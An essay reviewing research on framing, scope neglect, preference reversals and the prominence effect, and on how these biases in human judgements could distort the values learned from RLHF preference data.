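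The dispute led to better tests. In 1993 a panel of economists under Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government to rely on careful interviews, preferably in person, and to distrust any survey whose answers did not change with the size of the benefit. In 1997 Richard Carson reviewed the surveys that had tested for this and found that in most of them people would pay more for larger benefits. The amounts still tend to rise much more slowly than the quantity, though it is often hard to say how fast they ought to rise. The nearly flat response, from $80 to $88, is therefore an extreme result from a weak survey. There is better evidence that people respond too little to quantity when they see only one number, but how much too little depends heavily on the method.

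Proportions may explain some of the insensitivity. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, point out that a raw number of deaths is hard to place on any scale, while a percentage runs from 0 to 100 and is easy to read. Ten deaths in a village of 200 therefore cause great concern, but ten deaths in a country of many millions seem negligible. This tendency could conflict with the belief that lives count equally, since the same number of people die in both cases. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, describe findings that people often even become less willing to donate to charity as the number of victims increases. They treat this as separate from the effect of identifying a victim, and suggest that the two work through different mechanisms.

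### A named child

Experiments on identified victims also concern the belief that every life has equal worth. Someone who holds this belief may still give more to one child with a name and a photograph than to a fund for millions of people she cannot picture.

Small and her colleagues tested this with real money. In their first study, they paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills each for filling in a survey about technology. Each then read a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version gave statistics, for instance that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. The other showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and said any donation would go to her. Before reading the letter, half of the participants read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific victims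 than to statistics.

Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. With the lesson, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson removed almost all of the inconsistency by cutting donations to Rokia. A later study with 159 people showed the same pattern. Rokia's letter brought in an average of $2.38, the statistics $1.14, and a letter containing both $1.43.

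Small and colleagues' explanation is that a vivid individual triggers sympathy quickly and automatically, and that deliberate thought can suppress this feeling but cannot easily create it. In their last study, before reading the letter, some participants did arithmetic problems and others reported their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19, and those who had reported feelings gave her $2.34. The type of exercise made no significant difference to donations when the letter gave statistics instead.

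Their own data fit the explanation less well than this suggests. In the first study, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings and donations were more closely correlated among those who read about her without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but each group had only about 30 people. The letters also differed in more than vividness. One described a donation as changing a particular girl's life and the other as a small contribution to a vast relief effort, so a donor who cared about visible results had a reason to treat them differently. Small and Loewenstein had earlier run a better-controlled test, in which they told potential donors that a charity either had already selected a family to receive a house or would select one later. Donors never learned which family it was, yet they gave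 more when the family had already been selected.

The main finding has not replicated. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the lesson and the combined letter in a preregistered study, committing publicly to a design and analysis before collecting data. FORRT, an open research network that keeps an atlas of replications, records the outcome as a failure. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations, to three decimal places, compared with 6% in the original first study. The 95% confidence interval for the new result had an upper limit of 0.3%.

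The rest of the literature does not look much stronger, even if Maier and colleagues' result is discounted because they asked about hypothetical donations, whereas Small and colleagues' participants had the bills in their hands. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. One of the experiments, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. When Maier's team reanalysed the collection with a method that corrects for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average fell to 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

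Related experiments have also failed to find an effect. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had reported that identifying a single victim increased helping, but identifying a group did not. A close replication with 1,835 Americans found no effect of identification, the number of victims, or the combination. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many, though it suggests that the design of the appeals or participants' analytical habits might explain why studies disagree.

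Vivid details may change what people feel without changing what they do. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child increased emotion in all three experiments that measured it, but did not increase willingness to donate in any of the four that tested it. A learner that sees only people's choices would not pick up a distortion from a feeling that didn't affect those choices. It would be unwise to base the second premise on the effect of identifying a victim, even though that effect is familiar from charity advertising.

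### Next year and tomorrow

The effects described so far concern particular values, such as the equal worth of lives. Distance in time could separate choices from almost any abstract value, if it has the effect that some psychologists claim.

According to construal level theory, people think about distant things in terms of a few abstract features and about near things in terms of concrete detail. Trope and Liberman developed the idea for distance in time in *Temporal Construal*, and later work extended it to distance in space, social distance and improbability. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a friend's wedding. A year before the wedding, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, while the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

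Values are abstract, so the theory predicts that they will have more influence on plans for the distant future. Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues (2009) tested this prediction in *When values matter*. According to *Manipulating the odds*, a study of cheating, they measured participants' values and then had them read eleven short scenarios, each describing an action that fitted one of the values. Participants' values correlated more strongly with their intentions for the distant future than with those for the near future. In another of the experiments, practical feasibility was the better predictor of near-future intentions.

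The theory would explain the annotator's mismatch without reference to flattery. If someone asked her what sort of chatbot she would like people to have next year, she would think of candour. But she would notice incidental details, including tone, when she had to choose within a minute between two replies in front of her.

*Manipulating the odds* also describes experiments by Rixom and Mishra, who prompted some people to think abstractly and others concretely. The abstract group behaved more honestly in general, but less honestly when a lie would earn money for charity. If both results are right, abstract thinking strengthens whichever value the situation brings to mind, so it would not reliably make the annotator more candid. The essay *Beware Far Values* argues that the distant view is the distorted one.

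All of this depends on the claim that distance makes people think more abstractly, and the largest test of that claim gave it little support. Calderon and teams from 77 other laboratories recruited 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. They asked each participant to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". In the experiment on time, participants imagined doing the actions either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose the abstract description for 0.32 more of the 19 actions on average. This difference was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment, which had 32 participants.

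The estimates for spatial distance and improbability were 0.04 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. Social distance appeared to make people think less abstractly, with an estimate of −0.27. This reversal vanished when the team accounted for a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tended to be more flattering than the concrete ones, so participants may simply have been kinder to people who resembled them.

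In a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, supporters of the theory object that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, that some translations lost the intended meaning, and that the distances were confusing or weak. They also report finding an effect of time in a reanalysis and a new experiment.

The complaint about attention has some basis, since 21.5% of participants in the experiment on time failed a question about what they had just imagined. When Calderon and colleagues removed those people, the estimate stayed at 0.08 but was no longer distinguishable from zero. Another of their analyses supports the theory more. For actions whose two descriptions were equally pleasant, imagining next year raised the odds of choosing the abstract description by about 25%. A small effect of time may therefore exist,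 but reliably detecting one of 0.08 would take nearly 5,000 participants, and the typical earlier study had 70.

None of this directly tests what Eyal and colleagues found, because Calderon and colleagues measured whether distance makes thinking more abstract, not whether abstract thinking gives values more influence. Values could predict distant intentions better for a simpler reason, such as people not yet knowing what will get in the way. Earlier replications mostly examined how distance affects judgement and behaviour, and their results were mixed, with some effects weaker than the originals and some in the opposite direction. It remains plausible that values guide distant plans more than near ones, but it is now in doubt whether abstract thinking explains this.

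### Whether expertise protects

Developers may not avoid these effects by hiring better judges. The physicians in McNeil and colleagues' study knew the treatments, and the wording still affected them. Moral philosophers are a stronger test of whether expertise helps with hypothetical dilemmas, because many of them have spent years thinking about these cases and about which differences between them matter.

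*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups. Participants judged pairs of scenarios, in an order that varied between participants. In one pair, someone either diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or pushes a man in front of it to save the five. People tend to judge the diversion more harshly when they see the push first. Other scenarios concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, and whether people deserve more blame when their carelessness happens to cause harm. The order shifted judgements by a similar amount in all three groups.

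After the scenarios, the philosophers also said whether they endorsed related general principles, and their answers depended substantially on the order in which they had seen the cases. This irrelevant feature seems to have influenced their judgements and, through them, their principles. For the relation between judgements and values, this is perhaps the most troubling of these results, because a person's stated principles can serve as a fixed standard for correcting biased judgements only if the biases don't affect the principles too.

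The follow-up study *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether reflection reduces these effects. Philosophers and other academics answered a trolley problem and a version of the disease problem. Some had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of wording or order, and philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics. Participants were also no less susceptible if they reported already knowing about framing effects, having held a stable opinion before the experiment, or being experts on the issues in question.

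A longer period of reflection, or an argument with a colleague, might have helped more than a forced pause. Expertise may also protect people better when they have facts to check. A programmer comparing two pieces of code can run them, but a philosopher judging a trolley problem has no similar test. Someone deciding how much a chatbot should soften its criticism of a short story is closer to the philosopher's position.

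### The effects that can support the second premise

The premise requires only that some judgements shift systematically, so framing and order effects are enough to establish it. Many laboratories have replicated the framing effect, and both effects appear even in experts, who have good reason to resist them. The experts' reaction also suggests that judges would not endorse the feature that moved them. A philosopher who knows the disease problem would be unlikely to defend her choice on the grounds that the question said "die" instead of "saved".

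Scope neglect can support the more limited claim that people who see a single quantity often respond to it too weakly. The identified-victim effect should not count as evidence until a large preregistered study replicates it. The finding on distant intentions is better treated as a hypothesis.

Framing can change both the direction and the strength of the preference a learner infers. Suppose a developer applies the standard choice model, with β set to 1, to the original answers to the disease problem. The answers to the "saved" version imply that the sure programme is better by about 0.94, while the answers to the "die" version imply that it is worse by about 1.27. More answers to either version would only make the learner more confident in the conclusion it drew from that version.

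Still, the disease problem was designed to be close to a tie, since both programmes save 200 people on average. Its results don't suggest that rewording would lead many people to save 200 lives when they could save 400 for certain. Wording and order probably matter most when a person's values favour the options almost equally, as they may for an annotator who cares about both candour and kindness.

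## How the way of asking shifts a judgement

A judgement can shift when the options are described the same way but the form of the answer changes, for example from choosing an option to naming a price for it. Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining a judgement, including its wording, order and response format. Anyone who collects preference data has to pick a format, so it matters whether a different one would have taught different values to a system trained on the data.

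### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of gambles. In one pair, the safer gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

Participants chose between a safer gamble and a long shot in each pair. Later they saw the gambles one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone with consistent preferences would ask more for the gamble she had chosen. But in the first experiment, nearly three quarters of the 173 participants asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer gamble. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in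 a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments, so they ran their own with real payments in 1979 and found the reversal too.

The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so sellers start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the chance of losing. When they choose, they don't have to state an amount, so the probabilities count for more.

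In his 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concluded more broadly that people facing an unfamiliar or difficult trade-off often have no existing preference to report. Instead, they form one while answering, called a constructed preference, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had compared the idea to a baseball umpire's claim that pitches are neither balls nor strikes until he calls them.

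Preference reversals alone don't prove that people construct their preferences when asked. A gambler could have a stable preference for the safer gamble and be bad at setting prices. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the possible causes in 1990, they attributed about two thirds of the reversals to people overpricing the long shot. The thesis is more convincing when there is no reason to think one way of asking is more accurate than the other, as when people weigh one group of patients against another. It doesn't apply to every choice, since people don't need to construct a preference for $10 over $5.

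A constructed preference, unlike a non-attitude, can draw on values the person really holds, but how the question is asked affects how much weight each value gets. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF annotators' responses often come from non-attitudes or constructed preferences, especially on the questions of value that matter most for alignment. They want developers to check whether responses express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

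### The prominence effect

When people choose between options, they tend to give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important or can most easily defend. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. They usually measure it by comparing people's choices with their answers to a matching task, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally attractive.

In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes for a country with about 600 road deaths a year. One would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people were asked to choose, about two thirds picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally good. Only about 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that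 saved more lives. Most implied that an extra $43 million was too much to pay to save 70 more people, or about $614,000 each.

People have to work out an exchange rate between lives and money to fill in a number. They can choose without one by asking which difference matters most, and "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to defend to other people.

Slovic had used a stricter design in 1975, in which the same people did both tasks. They first matched pairs of baseball players, described by batting average and home runs, so that the two players in each pair seemed equally valuable, and later chose between them. If people had valued the two players equally, they should have chosen each about half the time, but they mostly chose the player with the better batting average.

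### Equal lives in one task and unequal in the other

Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, applied Slovic's design to medical aid. In the version about men and women, it worked as follows:

1. A participant imagines a job in which she decides how to fund medical projects. She sees two that are identical except that one treats women and the other treats men.
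2. One project will treat 100 patients, and the number for the other is blank. She fills in the number that makes the projects equally attractive. If she writes that 100 men match 100 women, she values them equally. If she writes 150 men, she values women more.
3. Later she sees the same pair with her own number filled in and has to choose one project. The instructions tell her to choose at random, for instance by flipping a coin, if she finds them equally attractive.

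The team first ran the experiment in Sweden, where 150 people made their choices at least a month after the matching task. Half of them filled in a survival rate instead of a number of patients. The team then ran it in the United States, where 435 people did both tasks in one sitting. In the matching task, 88% of the Swedes and 95% of the Americans treated women and men as equally valuable. When those same people had to choose, 84% of the Swedes and 82% of the Americans helped the women.

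The American results for six of the dilemmas were:

| Favoured group or project, and the alternative | Valued both equally when matching | Of these, chose the favoured one | Of those who valued the favoured one more, still chose it when it treated fewer people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 95% | 82% | 60% (15 people) |
| Americans, Germans | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Children, adults | 57% | 88% | 83% |
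| Runners and dieters, smokers and drinkers | 46% | 83% | 73% |
| No side effects, small risk of a deadly one | 26% | 97% | 59% |
| Existing patients, future patients | 15% | 98% | 82% |

The last column is closest to Slovic's baseball experiment, because these people faced a real trade-off. Someone who had said that 150 adults were worth 100 children would usually choose the 100 children. A seventh dilemma gave no stable result. In Sweden, 79% chose a project for patients who would certainly die without treatment over one for patients who had some chance anyway, but only 46% of the Americans did.

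The order of the projects might explain part of the Swedish result, because the women's project always came first and 61% of the Swedes chose the first of two identical projects. It can't explain the American result, because the team varied the order there and people chose each of the two identical projects about equally often.

The matching task has its own weakness because people find it confusing. In one check, the American participants matched two projects that differed only in cost, and just 58% gave answers that favoured the cheaper one. The team excluded people who failed several such checks, but some confusion probably remained. Writing "100" is also the easiest way to finish the task, but laziness can't explain most of the 95%, since the same people wrote other numbers when the question was about existing and future patients.

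In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) tested whether experts show the effect too. They recruited 1,217 members of the Swedish public and 131 members of an international society for health-care priority setting. In one scenario, about 1,000 people would die of cancer within a year unless they received one of two treatments. The first cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients immediately. The second killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it as attractive as the first. When they later chose between the two at that cost, 90% of the public and 81% of the experts took the safer treatment. In a scenario about a slipped disc with a risk of paralysis, the shares were 94% and 86%.

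The effect was therefore somewhat smaller among experts, but still large. These figures leave out everyone who priced the safer treatment no higher than the riskier one. In the cancer scenario, that removed nearly half of the members of the public (557 of 1,217). Persson and colleagues think most of these people were protesting against putting a price on health. If so, the results exclude the people who objected most strongly to the trade-off.

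### What a learner would infer

Suppose a developer asks people to choose between saving 100 women and saving 100 men, and 80% choose the women. With β set to 1, the standard choice model implies a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. That is more than three times the frank reply's advantage of 0.4 in the earlier example.

People who value women and men equally still have to choose, and if 80% of them settle ties by helping the women, the model will estimate a difference in value where there is none. The error grows as more people break ties the same way. Among the Americans who had valued existing and future patients equally, 55 chose existing patients and one chose future patients, from which the model would estimate a difference of about 4.

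A developer could tell a tie-breaker from a real preference by varying how many patients each project saves. Suppose each additional patient saved adds 0.1 to the reward. A real difference of 1.39 in reward would then be worth about 14 patients, and about 60% of people would still choose to save 100 women over 110 men. If people were only breaking ties, nearly all of them would switch once the other project saved 101 men. A system trained only on pairs with equal numbers, and given a separate value for each extra patient, would choose to save 100 women over 113 men even if all its annotators found that unjust.

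The experiments can't show how many people would switch, because participants only saw pairs they had made equal. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how common the effect is, not how large it is. They suggest raising the price of the safer treatment until people change their minds.

A "tie" button helps only if the developer keeps the ties. Suppose the Americans had used one the way they answered the matching task, with 95% marking a tie, 3.2% choosing the women and 1.9% choosing the men. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the estimated difference is about 0.03. If the developer discards ties, as some do because the usual training objective can't use them, the estimate rises to ln(3.2/1.9), or about 0.52, and uses the answers of only one person in twenty. Ties can also be ambiguous. Erlandsson and colleagues point out that when someone prefers not to choose,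 it isn't always clear whether nobody will be helped or someone else will decide.

### Whether the choice or the matched number shows the value

Participants who wrote "100" and then helped the women did not contradict themselves, because someone who is indifferent may take either option. The bias appears only across many people. If they had chosen at random, for example by flipping a coin as the instructions suggested, their choices would have split evenly.

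Matching lets people say that two groups count equally, or state how much more one counts. A person's "100" is therefore better evidence of whether she believes that lives have equal worth than her answer to a question on which she can't express equality. But she may also write "100" because it is the respectable answer. Erlandsson and colleagues suspect, though they call this speculative, that in both tasks people look for the answer they can most easily justify. Valuing women and men equally is easy to justify, and when a choice rules that out, helping the women is the next easiest. They also suggest that the 100 already on the page may act as an anchor, so that people write numbers closer to it than their real views would imply. In that case, some of those who chose 100 children over 150 adults would really consider 300 adults equal to 100 children, and their choices would be closer to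 their values than the numbers they wrote.

Choices are more familiar and resemble the decisions that doctors and officials have to make, but they are very poor evidence about exchange rates, such as how many patients of one kind a system should give up for another. We can learn almost nothing about that rate from a forced choice between matched projects, whereas even a noisy matching answer gives us some information about it.

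For women and men, the matching answer seems the better guide to the abstract value. Large majorities in two samples gave it, and a tie-breaker explains the choices without assuming that anyone thinks men's lives are worth less. For children and adults, the evidence is less clear. Many people openly valued children more in the matching task, and there can be good reasons to do so, such as the years children have left. The two tasks give different estimates of how strong that preference is, perhaps because many participants had never decided how much more they value children.

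The prominence effect may lead annotators of chatbot replies to favour caution rather than flattery. Suppose one reply is more useful and the other more cautious, and an annotator finds them equally good. If she thinks a supervisor is less likely to question the cautious choice, she may choose it every time, and the reward model will assign caution a much higher value than she does. The experiments on medical projects make this plausible but did not test it.

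### One at a time or side by side

The format also determines whether people see the options together. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger dictionary, on average $27 against $19. When each student saw only one, the average was higher for the smaller dictionary, at $24 against $20.

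Hsee explains this by arguing that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When people see the dictionaries side by side, they can compare the number of entries, and that difference outweighs the torn cover. The same explanation may apply to the survey about drowning birds, in which each person saw only one of the three numbers.

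The joint judgement seems better here, because a buyer presumably wants a dictionary for its entries. But comparison can exaggerate a difference that nobody would notice in use. Someone may pay much more for the slightly sharper of two televisions in a shop and never see the difference at home. Similarly, chatbot users usually see one reply, while annotators often see two.

By Hsee's reasoning, an annotator who read only the flattering reply to the short story would notice its pleasant tone but might not realise that it left out two serious criticisms. If the annotator also read the frank reply, the omission would be obvious. Seeing both replies should therefore make the annotator more likely to prefer the frank one, unless it also makes the difference in tone more striking.

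### Ratings and rankings of model outputs

Developers can ask annotators to score each reply separately or to say which of two is better. These formats differ in whether annotators see the replies together and in whether they give a score or a choice, so when the results disagree, either difference could be the cause.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the formats using replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for each reply and, independently, pairwise comparisons in which people could answer "equal". They checked whether people had also preferred the higher-scoring reply in the comparison. Over 500 pairs, the two formats disagreed 59% of the time.

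This number overstates the conflict, because in 45% of pairs one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The formats favoured opposite replies in only 14%. People also disagree when the format stays the same. When the team compared one annotator's rankings with the majority of three others, giving half credit where only one side said "equal", agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the comparison of ratings with rankings the same way gives about 63%, so the change of format may have added little to the ordinary disagreement between annotators. The same person can also be inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time.

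Bansal and colleagues' other experiment is more informative, because it shows that the format can affect which model looks best. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies from Alpaca. Human judges then assessed how often the picks beat replies from a reference model. When the judges compared replies directly, the comparison-based picks raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-based picks raised it by 5.3. When the judges scored replies separately, the increases were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. With 553 prompts, the second gap is too small to mean much, but the comparison-trained system no longer had a clear lead. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format could therefore overestimate the improvement.

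The reason for the difference is unclear. According to the paper's abstract, people gave denser replies higher scores but favoured accuracy when comparing replies. In an example in the paper, however, the people comparing replies liked the dense one and the people scoring them penalised it.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, later tested whether irrelevant features sway AI judges more in comparisons than in separate scoring. The researchers recorded which of two replies a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing reply to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The judges switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of cases when they compared the two, and about 9% when they scored each one separately. For flattery alone, the figures were 35% and 10%.

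In another test, four open models judged pairs of replies that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, and were told to consider nothing else. When they scored the replies separately, the scores tied in 85–93% of cases, but when they compared the replies directly, they declared a tie in only 2–7%, although they were allowed to. This resembles the choice between equal aid projects, with style as the tie-breaker. When one reply broke the instructions, the separate scores usually identified the better one, so insensitivity alone doesn't explain their stability. People may not respond to style in the same way as these models.

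Some evidence from human annotators favours comparisons over scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that people judging aesthetic quality agreed more closely when they compared items than when they scored them. One reason is that they used the scale differently. One annotator gave an extreme score, 1 or 5, in 10% of cases, and another did so in 81%. Comparisons remove this problem, though agreement would also rise if annotators broke ties in the same way.

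Developers can collect both scores and comparisons. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes evaluations in which annotators score two replies from 1 to 5, then say which is better and by how much, with a tie allowed. Developers could then at least see any conflict between the scores and the comparison. But because annotators see both replies in the same task, the scores are not separate evaluations in Hsee's sense.

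### Raters under strain

The way a developer collects judgements includes the conditions in which annotators work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesises that annotators under prolonged stress favour replies that comfort the user immediately, validate feelings without reservation, and put off practical advice. It presents no direct evidence of this effect. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who report repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little support. Some annotators may also moderate content, or meet distressing conversations while comparing replies, but there is little public information on this.

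They also calculate how such a shift could reach the trained model. If a fraction f of judgements come from strained annotators, and strain raises the probability of preferring a comforting reply by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47 in favour of the comforting reply, however many judgements the developer collects. The reward model then learns a reward difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Training can magnify this difference when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of the comforting reply over the other would rise by a factor of exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. The values of f, δ and the penalty weight are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for this effect.

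Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their answers correlate at 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes any estimate of the average shift less certain, though it doesn't make the shift itself larger.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could run. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and cases on the border between offering support and refusing for safety. The auditor collects at least five replies to each prompt from every model and measures features such as how early validation appears and how much of it comes before any advice. The strain hypothesis predicts that these features will be concentrated in replies to prompts about distress, whereas training that simply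 made a model warmer should make its replies warmer on every kind of prompt.

The planned pilot would apply these measures to three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. Its designers acknowledge that it can show whether the measures work, but not whether strain caused any pattern in the results. A developer might also have deliberately trained a model to be especially comforting to distressed users. For Tulu 3 8B, GPT-4o, not human annotators, judged the newly generated comparisons used in training.

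A direct test would need records of each annotator's judgements over time, which companies rarely release, or an experiment that assigns annotators to neutral or stressful conditions. Even if their preferences changed, someone would still have to decide whether the change was a bias. A strained annotator might be less able to judge what helps a distressed user, or might understand better than a rested colleague why such a user doesn't want a reply that opens with advice.

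## Whether the judgement or the value should give way

The annotator believes in candour but picks the flattering reply. She can infer from the conflict that something is wrong, but not whether it is the choice or the belief. She could dismiss the choice as a lapse, conclude that she values candour less than she thought, or adjust both. Philosophers have defended each of these responses, mostly with much grimmer examples.

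### Reasons to discount the judgement

The best-known argument for siding with general principles starts from the trolley problem. Most people would divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Many philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies the difference. One candidate, from Kant, forbids using a person merely as a means. Pushing uses the stranger's body to stop the trolley, whereas the death of the person on the side track plays no part in saving the five. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, describes a variant that this principle does not fit. The side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man lying on the loop. Diverting it uses him as a means, yet most people still think it right.

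The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene asked why people react differently to the two cases rather than what might justify the difference. He proposed that the thought of killing someone with bare hands provokes a strong emotional response that the thought of throwing a switch does not. In the switch case, people therefore fall back on minimising harm. When he scanned people's brains, areas associated with emotion were more active as they judged "personal" harms like the push. The minority who approved of such harms to save lives took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome the emotion. Singer called these results preliminary. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the difference in speed depended on a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the harm.

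Singer's argument from these findings has five steps:

1. People condemn the push and accept the switch because violence at close range provokes an emotional response that violence at a distance does not.
2. They respond this way because, for most of our evolutionary history, people could only harm one another at close range.
3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible 200 years ago.
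4. If two judgements differ because of a morally irrelevant feature, the difference is no evidence that the cases differ morally.
5. So there is probably no moral difference between the push and the switch, and no point in searching for a principle that would explain one.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes such arguments as combining a claim about what caused a belief with a claim that causes of this kind do not track the truth. In its example, adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that he believes this only because he was given a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief may still be true, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. Likewise, debunking a moral judgement removes its support without proving it false.

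Singer's argument depends most on its third step, which is itself a moral judgement. Singer accepts that Greene's data cannot prove a moral view right or wrong. Critics such as Selim Berker argue that this makes the neuroscience almost irrelevant, because anyone who already thinks that closeness doesn't matter can dismiss the difference without a brain scan, and nobody else has to accept the third step. The critics' conclusion seems a little too strong. Someone who thought she was following Kant's rule might be surprised to learn that closeness explains her verdicts, just as the annotator might be surprised to learn that tone explains her picks. Psychologists can identify the feature, and she can then ask whether she would defend it.

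### Whether principles escape the same argument

Even if the argument works, it only removes the reason for treating the two cases differently. A person could become consistent by agreeing to push the stranger or by refusing to divert the trolley. Singer thinks she should push because five deaths are worse than one, so his conclusion holds only if the argument doesn't also undermine that belief.

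Singer argues that natural selection favours concern for relatives, for people who return favours and perhaps for members of one's own group, but that caring about strangers as such brings no advantage. Impartial concern is therefore unlikely to be an evolved reflex. He suggests that it may be closer to a rational insight, like Henry Sidgwick's axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's.

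This defence has several gaps. The essay *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* mentions the worry that the urge to help the greatest number might be an evolved shortcut for getting help in return. Singer's belief also depends on the idea that it is bad for people to die, which evolution could easily explain, since creatures indifferent to death would have left fewer descendants. Finally, a belief without an evolutionary explanation may still have a cultural one. Singer attributes common views of abortion and suicide to nearly 2,000 years of Christianity, and the belief that all people have equal worth also has a long religious history.

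Some philosophers extend the argument to every moral belief. Sharon Street argues that natural selection shaped our values in general and had no tendency to favour true ones, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they matched moral truths that exist independently of us. She concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes. If the argument extends this far, the principle about five deaths is no safer than the reaction to the push. Some critics reject debunking arguments altogether because of this overreach. Dale and Saad more moderately suggest that when an argument threatens a very large share of someone's beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up the beliefs.

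Debunking therefore works best against a particular judgement when someone has identified what caused it and the person who made it rejects that cause as a good reason for it. General principles are open to debunking too.

### What follows from framing effects

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's case against relying on intuitions needs no story about evolution. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

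1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where these are unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions need confirmation from something else they believe.
2. Intuitions that are open to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are open to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances need independent confirmation.

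The conclusion is milder than Singer's, because an intuition can stand if something else supports it.

Demaree-Cotton objects that the argument leaves out the size of the effects. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a likely defect in the car he is selling. When participants read the version with a stranger as the buyer first and the version with a friend last, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse. In the opposite order, 66% did. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton infers that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. The average was 80% across the experiments she surveyed that found an effect. She tentatively considers this reliable enough for people to trust an intuition until they find a reason not to. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of clear unreliability was a 45% chance of error.

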